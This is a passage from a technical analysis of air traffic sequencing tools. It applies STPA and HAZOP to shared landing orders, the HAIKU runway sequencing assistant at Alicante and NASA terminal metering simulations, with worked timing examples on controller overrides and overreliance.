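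Applying that check to A and B immediately shows that both units hold a model of the same landing order and that nothing in the concept keeps the models consistent. This exposes the problem before anyone has written software, while design changes are still cheap. Fleming and Leveson compare their method with an older style of early analysis, which gave the cause of one hazard only as "human error".

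In the American concept the researchers studied, controllers could negotiate a flight's path with its crew and also with its airline's operations centre, so the aircraft might receive two different approved paths. The researchers preferred to change the control structure rather than write detailed rules to keep the negotiations consistent. Their changes would either prevent the two negotiations from happening at once or have the airline stop negotiating around departure. For A and B, the equivalent is to forbid any new change to the pair while either unit is still dealing with the previous one.

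Kopeikin and colleagues treat combinations in more detail. They list every way in which two or more controllers can give or withhold their commands, and the analyst then asks in what context each combination is unsafe. There are 16 combinations for two controllers with two commands each. Applying the procedure to the choice between two versions produces the four lines of the table above, including the mismatch at 12:32, which is easy to miss after finding the one at 12:30.

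A second list covers whether one controller starts or ends an action before another starts or ends theirs. Suppose both units receive version 2, and B's controller ends the speed reduction at 12:05, but A's controller has not yet started one. For a while both aircraft are aiming for 12:30. If A can slow by at most 10%, to 378 knots, its controller has to begin the reduction by 12:12 for A to arrive at 12:32 by speed alone. After that, A's unit can no longer achieve version 2, although it is still on the screen. The order therefore needs an expiry time, which the table of four version combinations does not show.

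The drawback is that there are many cases to check, since three controllers with two commands each already have 64 combinations, and a real arrival stream has more controllers and more commands. Kopeikin and colleagues have an algorithm that automates part of the search. They also define nine features of shared control to help find causes, including transfer of authority, which corresponds to the handover, and cognitive alignment, meaning whether the controllers' models match. In 101 interactions they collected from the aerospace literature, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those in use, though they do not present the sample as representative.

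*A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures* (Poh, 2025) uses STPA scenarios to compare different ways of assigning responsibilities. One of its cases is the 2002 Überlingen collision, which killed 71 people. A controller told one crew to descend while their onboard collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb. The crew followed the controller, and the other aircraft was also descending, on the advice of its own system. Either the controller's instructions or the onboard systems' advice could have resolved the conflict if everyone involved had followed it, just as either version 1 or version 2 could work if everyone used it.

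For the arrival stream, such a comparison might be between two separate units and a single sector that takes both aircraft well before the merging point. The single sector removes the mismatch for A and B but concentrates the workload, so it reduces the risk of H-1 somewhat and increases the risk of H-3. Poh also requires designers to record their assumptions and check that they stay true. One assumption to record here would be that both units receive an update within ten seconds.

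Finding a flaw that someone has already described is an easy test for any method, and these sources do not apply their extensions to an arrival manager shared between units. In this example, early concept analysis reveals the most for the least work. Listing the combinations is worth the effort mainly for the timing cases.

### Keeping the units on one order

Every landing order needs a version number, and every display and message that uses a time from it should include that number. Software can then detect a mismatch, though not prevent it, by comparing the numbers the two units hold. This takes seconds, whereas without version numbers the only sign of a mismatch is two aircraft converging.

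**Each landing order needs one owner.** The airport's sequence manager owns the runway order. The owner is less obvious at a merging point that serves two airports, because each airport has its own sequence manager and the Center Manager is software. The requirements have the Center Manager alert the sequence manager when its input data look suspect, but they do not specify which of the two then decides. The owner should be a named position, and other units should send it requests instead of making local changes.

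**A change should take effect only after both units acknowledge it.** At 12:05 the owner proposes version 2, to start at 12:07. If both units accept in time, the owner confirms and they switch to version 2. If either declines or fails to answer, the owner withdraws the proposal and version 1 remains in force. The proposal must expire before 12:12, when A's unit can no longer carry it out. The controller responsible for the aircraft must acknowledge the change personally, because an automatic receipt shows only that a computer received the message.

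If messages can get lost, no fixed number of acknowledgements can make both units certain that they agree. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Suppose both units accept version 2 of the landing order, but the confirmation reaches only B's unit. B's unit switches to version 2, while A's unit cannot tell whether to switch.

Neither of A's two times is safe against both of B's. If A's unit keeps the old version when in doubt, A stays at 12:30 while B moves there. If A's unit switches anyway, but the confirmation to B's unit was the one that got lost, A's new time conflicts with B's old one.

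**The safe default therefore has to work whatever the other unit does.** Separation by level would do this if each route had its own standing level at the merging point, at least 1,000 feet from the others, and aircraft kept to it until the owner confirmed that the versions match. A and B could then cross in the same minute without losing separation, and the next controller would have time to put them in sequence. Software in both units should also mark the pair as unresolved and prompt the controllers to call each other.

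A simulation could test this by delaying or dropping messages to one unit, moving the freeze horizons apart, and placing changes in the middle of handovers. The testers would measure how long any pair of units stays on different versions and count how often the default is used. The default holds aircraft at separate levels, which interrupts descents and takes up airspace. If a learned tool triggers it every few minutes, the protection against H-1 will contribute to H-3, and the remedy is to let the tool change the order less often.

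## A learned runway sequencing assistant at Alicante

A single control tower can also have two versions of the runway order if the software changes the order on the screen and the controller does not notice. This could happen with the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a prototype for tower controllers at Alicante, Spain's busiest single-runway airport. ISA proposes the order in which the next arrivals and departures should use the runway. The EU-funded research project HAIKU developed it, and Alicante does not use it in live operation.

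Stroeve and colleagues used ISA as the worked example for a framework for assessing AI in aviation. They suggest adding STPA to the framework but did not apply it themselves. The two scenarios and the test results below come from their work or HAIKU's. The unsafe control actions, safety constraints and timings come from a separate STPA based on those scenarios.

### From aircraft positions to a new order

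ISA predicts landing times with XGBoost, the decision-tree method that served as a baseline in the Incheon and Changi tests. The model takes an arriving aircraft's characteristics, position and speed, and outputs the number of seconds until landing. ISA has separate trained models for westward and eastward landings and uses the one that matches the active runway.

The engineers trained these models on about 1,000 hours of training simulations for Alicante rather than on real traffic. The simulations contained roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures. They averaged 20 movements an hour, half the rate of the busy period in HAIKU's later trial. Simulated aircraft probably also behave more regularly than real ones. Stroeve and colleagues recommend developing the predictor with data from real operations and testing it in abnormal wind and with military aircraft, because it may perform poorly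 in conditions that the simulations left out.

They give no figure for the predictor's error. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists a separate HAIKU report that was to cover the performance of the project's models, including their accuracy and what to do if it was unacceptable.

A conventional optimiser then chooses the order using mixed-integer linear programming, a method for problems in which some decisions are yes or no, such as whether one aircraft goes before another. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, explain that the optimiser looks for the order in which the last flight on the list uses the runway as early as possible. Controllers from Alicante supplied the constraints. The optimiser also needs taxi times, pushback times and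 a separation between consecutive flights, which the user can adjust. Kirwan co-authored both this paper and the assessment, so the assessment is not fully independent of the design.

Minimising the time of the last flight does not always determine a single order. If two similar departures are waiting behind an arrival, swapping them does not change when the second one leaves, so the optimiser scores both orders equally. Unless the software penalises changes, a one-second update could swap the two strips for no benefit, and the controller would still have to read the change.

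The result appears on the electronic flight strips, the on-screen labels that tower controllers use to track each aircraft. In an example from Stroeve and colleagues, a Ryanair flight is due to land first, KLM321 to take off second and BAW412 to land third. BAW412 is approaching too fast, and ISA calculates that it would arrive too soon after KLM321 takes off. ISA therefore swaps the two. The numbers on the strips blink, a magenta box marks the change, and a short text gives the reason. ISA can detect a fast arrival further out than a controller normally would.

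A rule-based module writes the explanations at four levels of detail. Level 1 gives an overview of the traffic and takes less than five seconds to read. Level 2 adds the change and its main reason, and takes less than ten seconds. Level 3 gives the data behind the change and takes up to a minute. Level 4 is a log of all changes for debriefing after the shift.

### Acceptance without an answer

ISA has no accept button. To reject the new order in the example, the controller selects the KLM321 strip and clears the flight for take-off by radio. ISA registers the selection and moves KLM321 back to second place. To accept, the controller clears BAW412 to land first. If the controller does nothing, the strips blink for ten seconds and then the new order stays. Stroeve and colleagues call this tacit interaction.

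This spares controllers from answering every suggestion in heavy traffic, but ISA gets no feedback on whether anyone saw the change. During the ten seconds, it receives no input whether the controller has agreed, is still thinking or is looking out of the window. In STPA terms, ISA controls what the strips show, but its process model has no reliable information on what the controller knows.

A controller who clears BAW412 first may have agreed with the change or may only have read the next strip on the display. The later clearance therefore does not show agreement either, and a count of acceptances in the log will include both cases.

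HAIKU's task analysis has the same gap. For each moment in the example, it lists what the aircraft are doing, what the controller believes and what ISA "believes". Ten seconds after ISA detects the problem, the analysis describes the controller as aware of the resequencing and ISA as treating the controller as informed. The controller may be aware most of the time, but nothing in the design checks this.

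The blinking also lasts only ten seconds. If a controller looks away for 30 seconds and a change appears at a random moment in that time, the blinking has a two-in-three chance of ending before they look back. Controllers who tried ISA in the simulator asked for changes to be more prominent and for critical warnings to come with sounds. Both would reduce missed changes, but ISA still would not detect which ones the controller had missed.

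Tacit acceptance also makes ISA harder to classify. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI tools by how much authority the human keeps. Stroeve and colleagues place ISA at level 2A, where the operator validates each proposed solution or comes up with another. That fits the clearances well, because no aircraft moves until the controller speaks. An analyst who looks only at the clearances could miss that the order on the strips is closer to level 2B, where the system makes the change and the operator overrides it if necessary.

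### The distracted controller

In Stroeve and colleagues' first scenario, an arrival is first in the order and a departure is waiting at the runway entrance. ISA predicts that the departure has time to go first and swaps the two. Something near the runway distracts the controller, who misses the change. The controller looks back, is briefly confused, then clears the departure for take-off because its strip now comes first. By then the arrival is close, and its crew go around to avoid a collision. In variant A the prediction was right, perhaps because the arrival had been delayed. In variant B it was wrong, for example because the training data did not represent the actual wind.

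To illustrate how the delay and the error combine, suppose that the departure needs 90 seconds after its clearance to leave the runway, and that ISA predicts the arrival will land 150 seconds after the swap.

| Prediction | Take-off clearance | Time between the departure leaving the runway and the arrival reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | At once | 60 s |
| Right | 40 s late | 20 s |
| 30 s too late | At once | 30 s |
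| 30 s too late | 40 s late | −10 s |

Together, the distraction and the prediction error bring the arrival to the runway while the departure is still on it, which is hazard H-2. Neither would use up the available time on its own. With a correct prediction, the controller would have to be more than a minute late for the same hazard to occur.

The controller could still catch the error on radar, because at 140 knots the arrival is 3.1 miles out when the late clearance comes, not the 4.3 miles that ISA's prediction implies. But a controller who has just returned to a changed screen has a reason to read the strips first. ISA also recalculates and should eventually put the arrival back in first place, but controllers in the simulator found that updates lagged, and a new calculation may repeat the prediction error.

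A go-around prevents a collision on the runway, but the arriving aircraft then climbs away close behind the departure, which can lead to H-1 (loss of separation in the air).

### The controller who disagrees

In the second scenario, the departure is first in the sequence. ISA predicts that the arrival will come too soon and moves it ahead of the departure, but the controller thinks there is enough time and clears the departure. In variant A, ISA is right because the arrival has taken a shortcut, and its crew may have to go around. In variant B, ISA is wrong, and the departure leaves on time with plenty of room.

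The controller sees the same strips in both variants, so they can distinguish them only if the explanation helps. Venditti and colleagues chose the phrase "Expected time to use the runway" with a time and the aircraft's new place. This is short, but the time depends on the prediction that the controller doubts. "BAW412 approaching too fast", an example from Stroeve and colleagues, is more useful because the controller can check the aircraft's speed on the radar.

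Level 3 contains the underlying data but can take a minute to read. With the timings above, the controller has only 60 seconds in which to issue a take-off clearance, so the opportunity may be gone by the time they have read the explanation.

The table puts both scenarios into STPA terms, with the take-off clearance as the control action. Only the first column comes from Stroeve and colleagues.

| Scenario | Unsafe control action | Cause | Safety constraint |
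|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted, prediction right | The controller clears the departure after the gap has become too short | The strips show the order but not how long it remains valid | ISA must show the latest time for the take-off clearance and withdraw the departure's place when that time passes |
| Distracted, prediction wrong | The controller clears the departure into a gap shorter than predicted | The strips and their explanation depend on the same wrong prediction | ISA must not put a departure ahead of an arrival unless the gap allows for a stated prediction error |
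| Disagrees, prediction right | The controller clears the departure although the arrival is too close | The controller's picture of the arrival is out of date, and the explanation gives nothing to check it against | The first warning must include the arrival's distance and speed |
| Disagrees, prediction wrong | None, because the clearance is safe | ISA's prediction is wrong, but the controller's judgement is right | Controllers must be able to override ISA without extra steps |

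The last line matters as much as the others. A designer who considered only the third line might make overriding harder, perhaps by adding a confirmation box. That would slow down a controller who is right to override and leave less of the gap to use.

The latest time for the clearance is probably the most useful of these constraints, because it works whether or not the controller saw the swap. If ISA allows for a 30-second prediction error, the time expires 30 seconds after the swap, so a controller who looks back after 40 seconds finds the arrival in first place again. However, ISA will sometimes hold back a departure that could have gone safely, because when the prediction is right, the table of timings still has 20 seconds to spare at that point.

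Another constraint could address the controller's silence. Moving an arrival ahead of a departure normally causes only a delay if the departure is still waiting short of the runway, but moving a departure ahead of an arrival can lead to H-2. ISA could therefore treat silence as acceptance when it moves an arrival forward, but keep the old order on the strips until the controller confirms that a departure may go first. The distracted controller would then look back and see the order they remembered.

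This rule needs an exception for a departure that is already on the runway or has permission to enter it, because moving the arrival ahead would not clear the runway. The confirmation also adds work, and controllers might get into the habit of confirming without looking. But it should be less of a burden than a button for every change, since it applies to only some of them.

### Guidewords and control loops

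HAIKU also ran a one-day hazard and operability study (HAZOP) on ISA in Madrid, between the two rounds of simulator trials. The chair and secretary worked with ISA's product owner, who was also a tower supervisor, and with three controllers who had used ISA in the first trial. They considered normal use, a shift handover and a go-around. They went through the task step by step, using guidewords such as "not done", "too late" and "other than" to find out how each step could go wrong.

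Under "not done", they asked what happens if ISA fails to detect a fast arrival. They decided that the controller would resequence the traffic anyway, perhaps a little late after coming to rely on ISA, and did not regard this as a safety consequence. Under "other than", they considered a false alarm, in which ISA changes the order for no good reason. They took this more seriously because it could damage trust, increase radio traffic, and produce a dangerous order if nobody noticed the error.

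The judgement about the missed arrival seems too lenient. The HAZOP table lists an unsafe landing sequence among the consequences, and the safeguards are the controller or the crew noticing the speed. As with the speed advisories, overreliance could weaken the controller safeguard, because controllers who expect a warning may watch less for fast arrivals. In STPA, the unsafe control action would be the controller not slowing BAW412 or changing the order while it is catching up. The analyst would then have to ask why the controller expected a warning.

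A difference in scope explains part of the contrast. The HAZOP covered only what ISA shows and how the controller reacts. No data scientists took part, so the team could consider a wrong output but not examine the data and calculations behind it. Stroeve and colleagues say that a HAZOP could cover those too. The fourth step of STPA requires analysts to ask how the data and calculations could lead to a wrong output, but the same six people would have had the same trouble answering that in an STPA.

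The methods differ more clearly in how they treat the departing crew. The HAZOP considered a crew who do not follow the new order, and Stroeve and colleagues also list pilots who misunderstand a change and enter the runway without clearance. Both treat the crew's behaviour as a deviation. But a crew can follow their instructions exactly and still be in the wrong place. Controllers sometimes give a conditional clearance, such as permission to line up on the runway behind the next landing aircraft. Suppose the KLM crew have permission to line up behind the Ryanair flight when ISA moves BAW412 into second place. The crew cannot see the strips, so once the Ryanair flight has passed, they enter the runway as instructed while BAW412 is approaching.

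The strips have a new order, but the crew have a clearance that fits the old one, even though nobody has disobeyed and nothing has failed. An analyst finds this mismatch by drawing the radio link between controller and crew and asking what each of them believes. A constraint could forbid ISA from moving an arrival ahead of a departure already cleared to enter the runway. ISA could meet this constraint if the controller enters clearances, because it receives them as data. If the arrival really is too fast, ISA should warn the controller that the KLM clearance needs cancelling.

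Several of the HAZOP's recommendations are that controllers should be ready to react and should not rely on the system completely or trust it too much. Such calls for vigilance come last in the order of precedence that MIT Lincoln Laboratory applied to interval management. But the HAZOP also produced design ideas, including a function to accept or reject changes, a short grace period before resequencing starts, and a limit of three strips per change to prevent a cascade. The prototype that Stroeve and colleagues describe still relies on tacit acceptance.

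In the HAZOP, the controllers also raised problems that a diagram cannot show, such as fatigue, medical emergencies, fuel shortages and traffic that escalates until new orders arrive faster than anyone can use them. They suggested using ISA only intermittently, to keep up their own skills. At the end, they felt that they could compensate for ISA's failures and keep the traffic safe, which is encouraging, although they had only discussed this and not tested it.

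None of this proves that STPA finds more than a HAZOP. The STPA started from scenarios that Stroeve and colleagues had already published, based partly on the HAZOP. This gives it the same unfair advantage that MIT Lincoln Laboratory criticised in earlier comparisons. Controllers from Alicante might also reject some of its constraints as impractical. For a tool like ISA, the sensible order would be to draw the control structure first, so that the controllers can correct it, and then use their experience to fill in the contexts.

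### Ninety-five requirements

After the first trial, ISA's designers spent a day with human factors specialists checking the design against 95 requirements. They took these from a set of 180 that combines EASA guidance with other sources, leaving out training and organisational readiness because it was too early to ask about them. Stroeve and colleagues report generally good compliance.

Three of the gaps bear directly on the two scenarios. ISA gives no estimate of how uncertain its advice is, and controllers cannot see which data it ignored. It also does not show the trade-offs behind a sequence, because the designers thought this would be too demanding during operations. They agreed that later versions could add all three to the more detailed explanations. A controller with a minute to decide is unlikely to open those, so it would be more useful for the optimiser to account for uncertainty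 by requiring a longer gap between aircraft.

One requirement is that the AI detect from the user's actions when the user has misunderstood it, and notify them. The designers counted this as met because ISA would blink and show an exclamation mark if the controller did something strange and potentially unsafe. In the first scenario, however, the distracted controller clears the aircraft that ISA has put first, which looks like agreement and so would not trigger the warning.

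A separate, broader review used a questionnaire of 108 questions about safety management and operations, which one expert answered with a moderator in less than two hours. It found that the project had not yet analysed how a declared fuel emergency, a hijack or military activity would affect ISA, and that controllers needed to see examples of AI errors during training. ISA's inputs include an emergency flag, according to Venditti and colleagues, but it only helps if somebody sets it and the optimiser handles it properly.

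### Eight simulator sessions

The second trial took place in spring 2025 in a full training simulator of the Alicante tower. Eight tower controllers with 3 to 17 years of experience each worked through a long session that included a period with 40 arrivals and departures an hour. ISA ran on a laptop beside them, and using it was optional. Afterwards they answered questions about its usefulness, accuracy and performance.

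HAIKU turned several of EASA's objectives for AI tools into specific tests for ISA. EASA's guidance is still preliminary, so passing the tests would not amount to certification.

| EASA objective | HAIKU's version for ISA | What controllers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a poor strategy and argue for a better one (HF-05) | Recognise a poor order resulting from the controller's actions and suggest a better one | Some thought ISA adapted well when pilots did not comply, but there were times when it could have been more efficient |
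| Tolerate user errors (HF-28) | Adjust to manual inputs and keep making recommendations | All agreed that ISA adapted to their decisions |
| Present explanations clearly and unambiguously (EXP-11) | Show explanations of the order and of changes to it | The explanations were clear and the display was intuitive |
| Define when explanations are available, given the urgency (EXP-15) | Explain changes with minimum delay and offer more detail on request | The timing was mostly right, but some wanted more time to react |

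HAIKU's version of HF-28 is easier to meet than EASA's, because a tool can adjust to manual input simply by rearranging its plan around whatever the controller does. EASA's version requires the tool to tolerate errors. If the controller has just cleared a departure in front of a fast arrival, that would mean helping to prevent the consequences, for example by giving a warning while there is still time to cancel the take-off. The controllers agreed that ISA adapted to their decisions, but this does not show whether it helps prevent the consequences of their errors.

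Controllers liked ISA most as an extra safety net, because it alerted them to possible conflicts. They were less impressed by its efficiency. Several found it too conservative, and each had a different idea of how tight a gap should be. Stroeve and colleagues rate its effect on efficiency as neutral, although ISA was built partly to help the airport handle more traffic.

They list reducing this conservatism as a possible improvement, but the gap also absorbs late clearances and prediction errors. In the example with the distracted controller, suppose ISA offered the departure a gap of 120 seconds instead of 150. A 40-second delay alone would then put both aircraft on the runway together, and a 30-second prediction error would leave no time to spare. The size of the errors and delays in real operations should be measured before the gap is shortened.

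Adapting ISA to each controller's style raises a similar problem. Controllers who prefer tight gaps would get them, and the software's margins might change when one controller takes over from another. Stroeve and colleagues warn that individual settings could reduce ISA's safety value and complicate teamwork, training and legal liability.

Overreliance is harder to judge from these sessions. One long session is too short for habits to form, and the controllers knew they were evaluating a new tool. Stroeve and colleagues list possible overreliance as a negative but uncertain factor, and recommend refresher training and regular work without ISA. A director of the air traffic company that helped develop ISA raised the same concern in an interview. Asked what most needed research, the director chose ways to prevent skill fade, the loss of skills that controllers would need if the AI failed. New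 controllers may be at greater risk because they might never learn to judge the traffic independently.

Legal responsibility could make controllers either more or less willing to follow the advice. Stroeve and colleagues note that a controller might be liable for trusting a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a right one. They add that blaming the controller would be unfair if most other controllers would also have relied on the tool. Tacit acceptance makes such a case harder to investigate, because investigators cannot tell from the log whether the controller trusted the advice or never saw it.

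### Testing with wrong advice

The trial did not test whether controllers notice when ISA is wrong. Stroeve and colleagues recommend testing this next by putting deliberately wrong advisories into the simulation and measuring how well controllers detect them. For this and other reasons, they conclude that ISA is not ready for trials in a working tower. They rate its safety between tolerable and acceptable, mainly because an undetected sequencing error could contribute to an aircraft being on the runway when it should not be.

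The simulator is a better test of the controllers than of the predictor. ISA's landing-time models were trained on simulated traffic, so more simulated trials will not show how they perform in real winds or with real crews. Running ISA on live data with its display hidden from the controllers would show this without risk to aircraft.

A test with wrong advice should include at least two kinds of error, a false alarm and a fast arrival that ISA fails to report. Controllers should not know when the errors will occur, and each should use ISA long enough beforehand to get used to it being right. Eight participants are also too few to show that controllers reliably catch wrong advice. If each faced one wrong advisory and all eight caught it, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

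Giving wrong advice would not be enough to test the distracted controller in variant A, where the advisory is correct and becomes dangerous only because the controller acts on it too late. The organisers would also have to stage an event near the runway, let ISA make a correct swap during it, and measure how long the controller takes to clear the departure and whether they check the arrival first.

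Those measurements could then be used in a computer model of the runway, which Stroeve and colleagues also propose, where the reaction times of controllers and pilots vary from run to run. Running the model thousands of times would give an estimate of how often two aircraft end up on the runway together and how this depends on traffic. The modellers can use STPA to decide what to include, such as the unseen swap and the crew who still hold the old clearance.

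## Terminal metering and the controller's choice to override or defer

At Alicante, a controller can accept a new landing order by doing nothing. Approach controllers using terminal metering have to give instructions, because the schedule sets a time for each aircraft at every merging point down to the runway, and only the speeds and headings they assign can keep the aircraft on schedule. They can assign the speed shown on the screen or a different one.

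NASA tested this way of working in sixteen simulations between 2012 and 2014. The software had no learned component, but the controller faces the same choice with a learned tool.

### Circles on the radar screen

*Enabling Performance-Based Navigation Arrivals* (Robinson, Thipphavong and Johnson, 2015) describes Terminal Sequencing and Spacing, a system NASA built to extend the metering schedule to the runway. When simulations of the system began, the schedule ended at the edge of approach controllers' airspace. Approach controllers in the United States could not see it and merged traffic mostly by vectoring. The new system freezes each aircraft's runway and scheduled times before the descent begins.

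Each aircraft has a circle on the radar screen, called a slot marker, that moves along the route and shows where the aircraft would be if it were on time. An aircraft behind its circle is late. The screen can also show a speed that would bring the aircraft to the next merging point on time. If no speed would do that, the screen shows how early or late the aircraft is, so a missing speed is less ambiguous than in the tool the MIT team studied.

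Speed changes alone cannot correct much this close to the runway. They can absorb 40 to 60 seconds on the longest routes through the terminal area, but less than 15 seconds on a straight-in approach. En-route controllers are supposed to deliver aircraft within 30 to 40 seconds of schedule, so a straight-in flight that arrives 35 seconds early can be within that tolerance and still need a heading change as well as a speed change.

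NASA found that 42% of flights stayed on their published arrival route without being vectored when metering went only as far as the terminal area. The figure was 68% when the schedule ran to the runway but approach controllers could not see it, and 92% when their screens showed the circles, runway and landing order. Adding the speed advisories and early/late figures made no significant difference, and controllers rated the circle the most useful part. A circle may also be easier to question than a number, because a controller can see when two circles are too close together.

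### The coordinator who edits the schedule

Controllers and traffic managers can both change a frozen time or runway by hand. Kupfer, Mercer and colleagues, in *Evaluation of an Arrival Coordinator Position in a Terminal Metering Environment*, studied one arrival coordinator who did this in a simulation of Phoenix in September 2013. He was a retired controller with 29 years' experience, nine of them in the same job at Phoenix, where approach staff have to follow the coordinator's directions.

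Flights from small airports nearby gave him the most work. The software did not have their routes and could not time them reliably, so he suspended them, which removed them from the schedule. He then looked for a gap, widened it if necessary by delaying a neighbouring flight or moving one to the other runway, and told the controllers which flight would follow which.

Software problems in the first half of the simulation left eight one-hour runs to analyse, four with these unscheduled flights and four without.

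| What the coordinator did | Four runs without unscheduled flights | Four runs with them |
|---|---|---|
| Moved one aircraft to a new time | 8 | 50 |
| Had the software find one aircraft another slot | 4 | 25 |
| Had the software reschedule an aircraft and all those behind it | 0 | 2 (changing 15 other flights) |
| Suspended a flight | 0 | 20 |
| Moved a flight to the other runway | 1 | 9 |
| Swapped the times of two aircraft | 0 | 2 |

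Frozen times changed 92 times (23 an hour) in the runs with unscheduled flights, compared with 12 times (3 an hour) in the others. Runs averaged 64 flights. When there were unscheduled flights, the schedule that controllers at Phoenix had changed every two or three minutes, even after the freeze.

The suspended flights had no circles or speed advisories, so controllers had to space them by other means, in the same stream as aircraft that had both. Controllers also lost track of the order. When a jet from the north-east was crossing over to land on the south runway, the controller for that runway asked, "Where is the Falcon going?" and, a little later, "Who goes behind who?" The coordinator said that neither side knew what was coming from the other unless he told them.

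The coordinator rated fitting in the unscheduled flights as somewhat easy and said that coordination with his team had decreased a lot. The controller handling those flights had a harder time because he had six aircraft at once, most of them on delaying vectors. The simulation exaggerated this problem, because in real operations the coordinator can hold such flights on the ground until there is a gap. Even so, a coordinator's confidence is weak evidence that the people who carry out the plan have understood it.

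Each edit took effect immediately, and the circles jumped on the controllers' screens. The coordinator asked for a "what-if" function to try out a change before making it.

### Why controllers in Rome make little use of theirs

In the NASA simulations, Hunt and Prevot found that experienced controllers who were new to the tools considered them acceptable, and Robinson and colleagues reported acceptable and often reduced workload. Acceptance can be lower in daily service. *Human-Centred Design in Air Traffic Control Systems*, Rossi's University of Bologna thesis, describes an arrival manager in Italy that controllers make limited use of because they do not accept it well.

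Rossi attributes this mainly to the display. The delay advice appears on a separate screen from the radar, and selecting an aircraft on one screen does not highlight it on the other. Rossi designed a version that puts the delay in the aircraft's radar label, with a colour showing the size of the delay, and showed it to two Rome controllers who had used the arrival manager since its installation in 2022. Both liked having the delay in the label, and one also wanted the label to light up for a few seconds whenever the delay changed.

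Rossi acknowledges that two controllers are too few to establish why a whole centre makes little use of its tool. But the NASA results fit the explanation, because there the schedule appeared on the radar screen itself. When Rossi asked the two controllers to read the time line and say which flights would have landed ten minutes later, one answered the first six and the other the first seven, so at least one experienced user had misread the plan.

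The Italian tool gives the delay to the outermost sectors first, and one controller said that small delays are hard to apply to an aircraft cruising at high speed. Controllers may therefore ignore such an advisory without distrusting it. The same controller said that the sequence manager is overloaded, because that person usually coordinates the area as well. This overload would be a serious weakness if the Rome traffic needed as many edits as the Phoenix simulation.

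### Four outcomes

Advice is good if following it in the actual traffic would keep the aircraft safely apart, and bad if it would not. With the controller's choice, that makes four outcomes:

| | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller follows it** | The aircraft land in the planned order with safe gaps | The controller carries out an unsafe plan |
| **Controller overrides it** | The controller breaks a safe plan | The controller avoids the immediate danger |

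For example, four aircraft are due to land on one runway at 160 knots. Jets A and B are scheduled for 12:10:00 and 12:11:15. The coordinator has promised 12:12:30 to a turboprop from a nearby airport, and has delayed jet C by 30 seconds, to 12:13:45, to make room. The turboprop is suspended, so the software has no record of it.

The coordinator now reschedules B and all the aircraft behind it. B's time does not change, but the software has no flight scheduled between B and C, so it returns C to 12:13:15. C's circle jumps forward. If the controller follows it, C ends up 45 seconds, or 2 miles, behind the turboprop, when the minimum is 3 miles. The unsafe control action is **the controller speeding C up to reach its circle while a suspended flight is using the gap ahead**. Nothing has failed, because the software correctly closed a gap that was empty in its schedule.

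Overriding good advice can have the same result. If the gap ahead of C is instead scheduled for a jet crossing over from the north side, C's time of 12:13:45 is correct. But C's controller has not heard about the jet, so the controller sees a wide gap, thinks the schedule is wasting runway time, and closes it. The unsafe control action is that **the controller speeds C up beyond its advised speed when another aircraft is on its way to the gap ahead**.

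Both cases involve the same clearance to the same aircraft. Training controllers to trust the tool more would help in the second case but do harm in the first. In both, the controller needs to know that the gap is taken. A safety constraint could therefore require the screen to show every promised gap, even when the software can't time the flight that will use it.

### A sound override that others do not know about

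Suppose A's crew need to go around a storm, so the controller sends B ahead. The override is sensible, but in the rush nobody enters the swap in the schedule. B will land at 12:10:00 and A at 12:11:15, but the coordinator's timeline still shows A first.

The coordinator then tells the controller handling the turboprop to put the turboprop behind B, meaning the gap at 12:12:30, but on the radar A is now behind B. If the controller follows the instruction literally, the turboprop and A will both aim for 12:11:15. The override was sound and the coordinator's plan fitted the schedule, but together they lead to H-1, the loss of separation.

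The swapped pair also have each other's circles. The next controller sees B as early and A as late, and might slow B by 20 knots and speed A up by 20, which would close the gap between them by a mile every 90 seconds. A controller who looks at both circles will probably notice the swap, but one who handles the aircraft one at a time may not.

The constraint is that a change of order must reach the schedule and every controller working with it before anyone uses the old order to plan another aircraft. If maintaining separation requires it, the controller should act first and then mark the pair as out of order, preferably with a single keystroke. The coordinator could also give a time with the order, because "12:12:30, behind B" would have exposed the mismatch.

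Published investigations that blame an arrival manager's advice are hard to find, but one involving a controller's spoken instruction at Jandakot, near Perth, shows what can happen when someone misses a change of order. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Jandakot separation incident leads to review of readback requirements*, a pilot missed the last part of an amended approach clearance, probably because of a traffic alert in the cockpit at that moment. The pilot flew the original clearance and passed a Cessna, reducing the separation between the two aircraft.

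The pilot's readback was incomplete, but the controller did not correct it because the manual did not explicitly require pilots to read back sequencing instructions. The investigators called this a missed opportunity. As with the KLM crew at Alicante, updating the controllers' screens is not enough if the crew still have the old clearance.

### Fewer errors, but fewer caught

Because overreliance can grow as a tool improves, a more accurate tool may let more errors through. The rates in this calculation are invented. Suppose that 5% of a tool's changes to the landing order are wrong and that controllers catch 80% of the errors. The share of changes that are wrong and uncaught is

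0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.01, or 1%

A better tool is wrong in only 2% of its changes, but controllers catch only 30% of its errors:

0.02 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.014, or 1.4%

| Per 1,000 changes | Wrong | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Better tool | 20 | 6 | 14 |

The better tool leaves fewer errors uncaught only if controllers catch more than half of its errors. If each tool made 23 changes an hour, as the coordinator did at Phoenix, controllers would miss an error about every 4.3 hours with the first and every 3.1 hours with the second. Many wrong orders only waste time, so not every missed error would endanger anyone.

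The real rates would be hard to measure. Someone would first have to decide which changes were wrong, judging by the traffic at the time rather than the outcome. Measuring the catch rate would require a test with deliberately wrong advice, like the one ISA still needs. How long controllers take to catch an error also matters, because after the turn to final approach a go-around may be the only option left.

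Busy periods need separate figures. Suppose the first tool is wrong in 2% of changes in light traffic and 8% in heavy traffic, and controllers catch 95% of errors in light traffic but only 65% in heavy traffic. With equal numbers of changes in each, the two rates still average 5% and 80%. But the share of changes with uncaught errors is 0.1% in light traffic and 2.8% in heavy traffic, which averages 1.45%. Multiplying the average error rate by the average share missed (20%) gives only 1%, because it ignores that most errors occur when controllers are least able to catch them.

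### Acting on a warning that may be false

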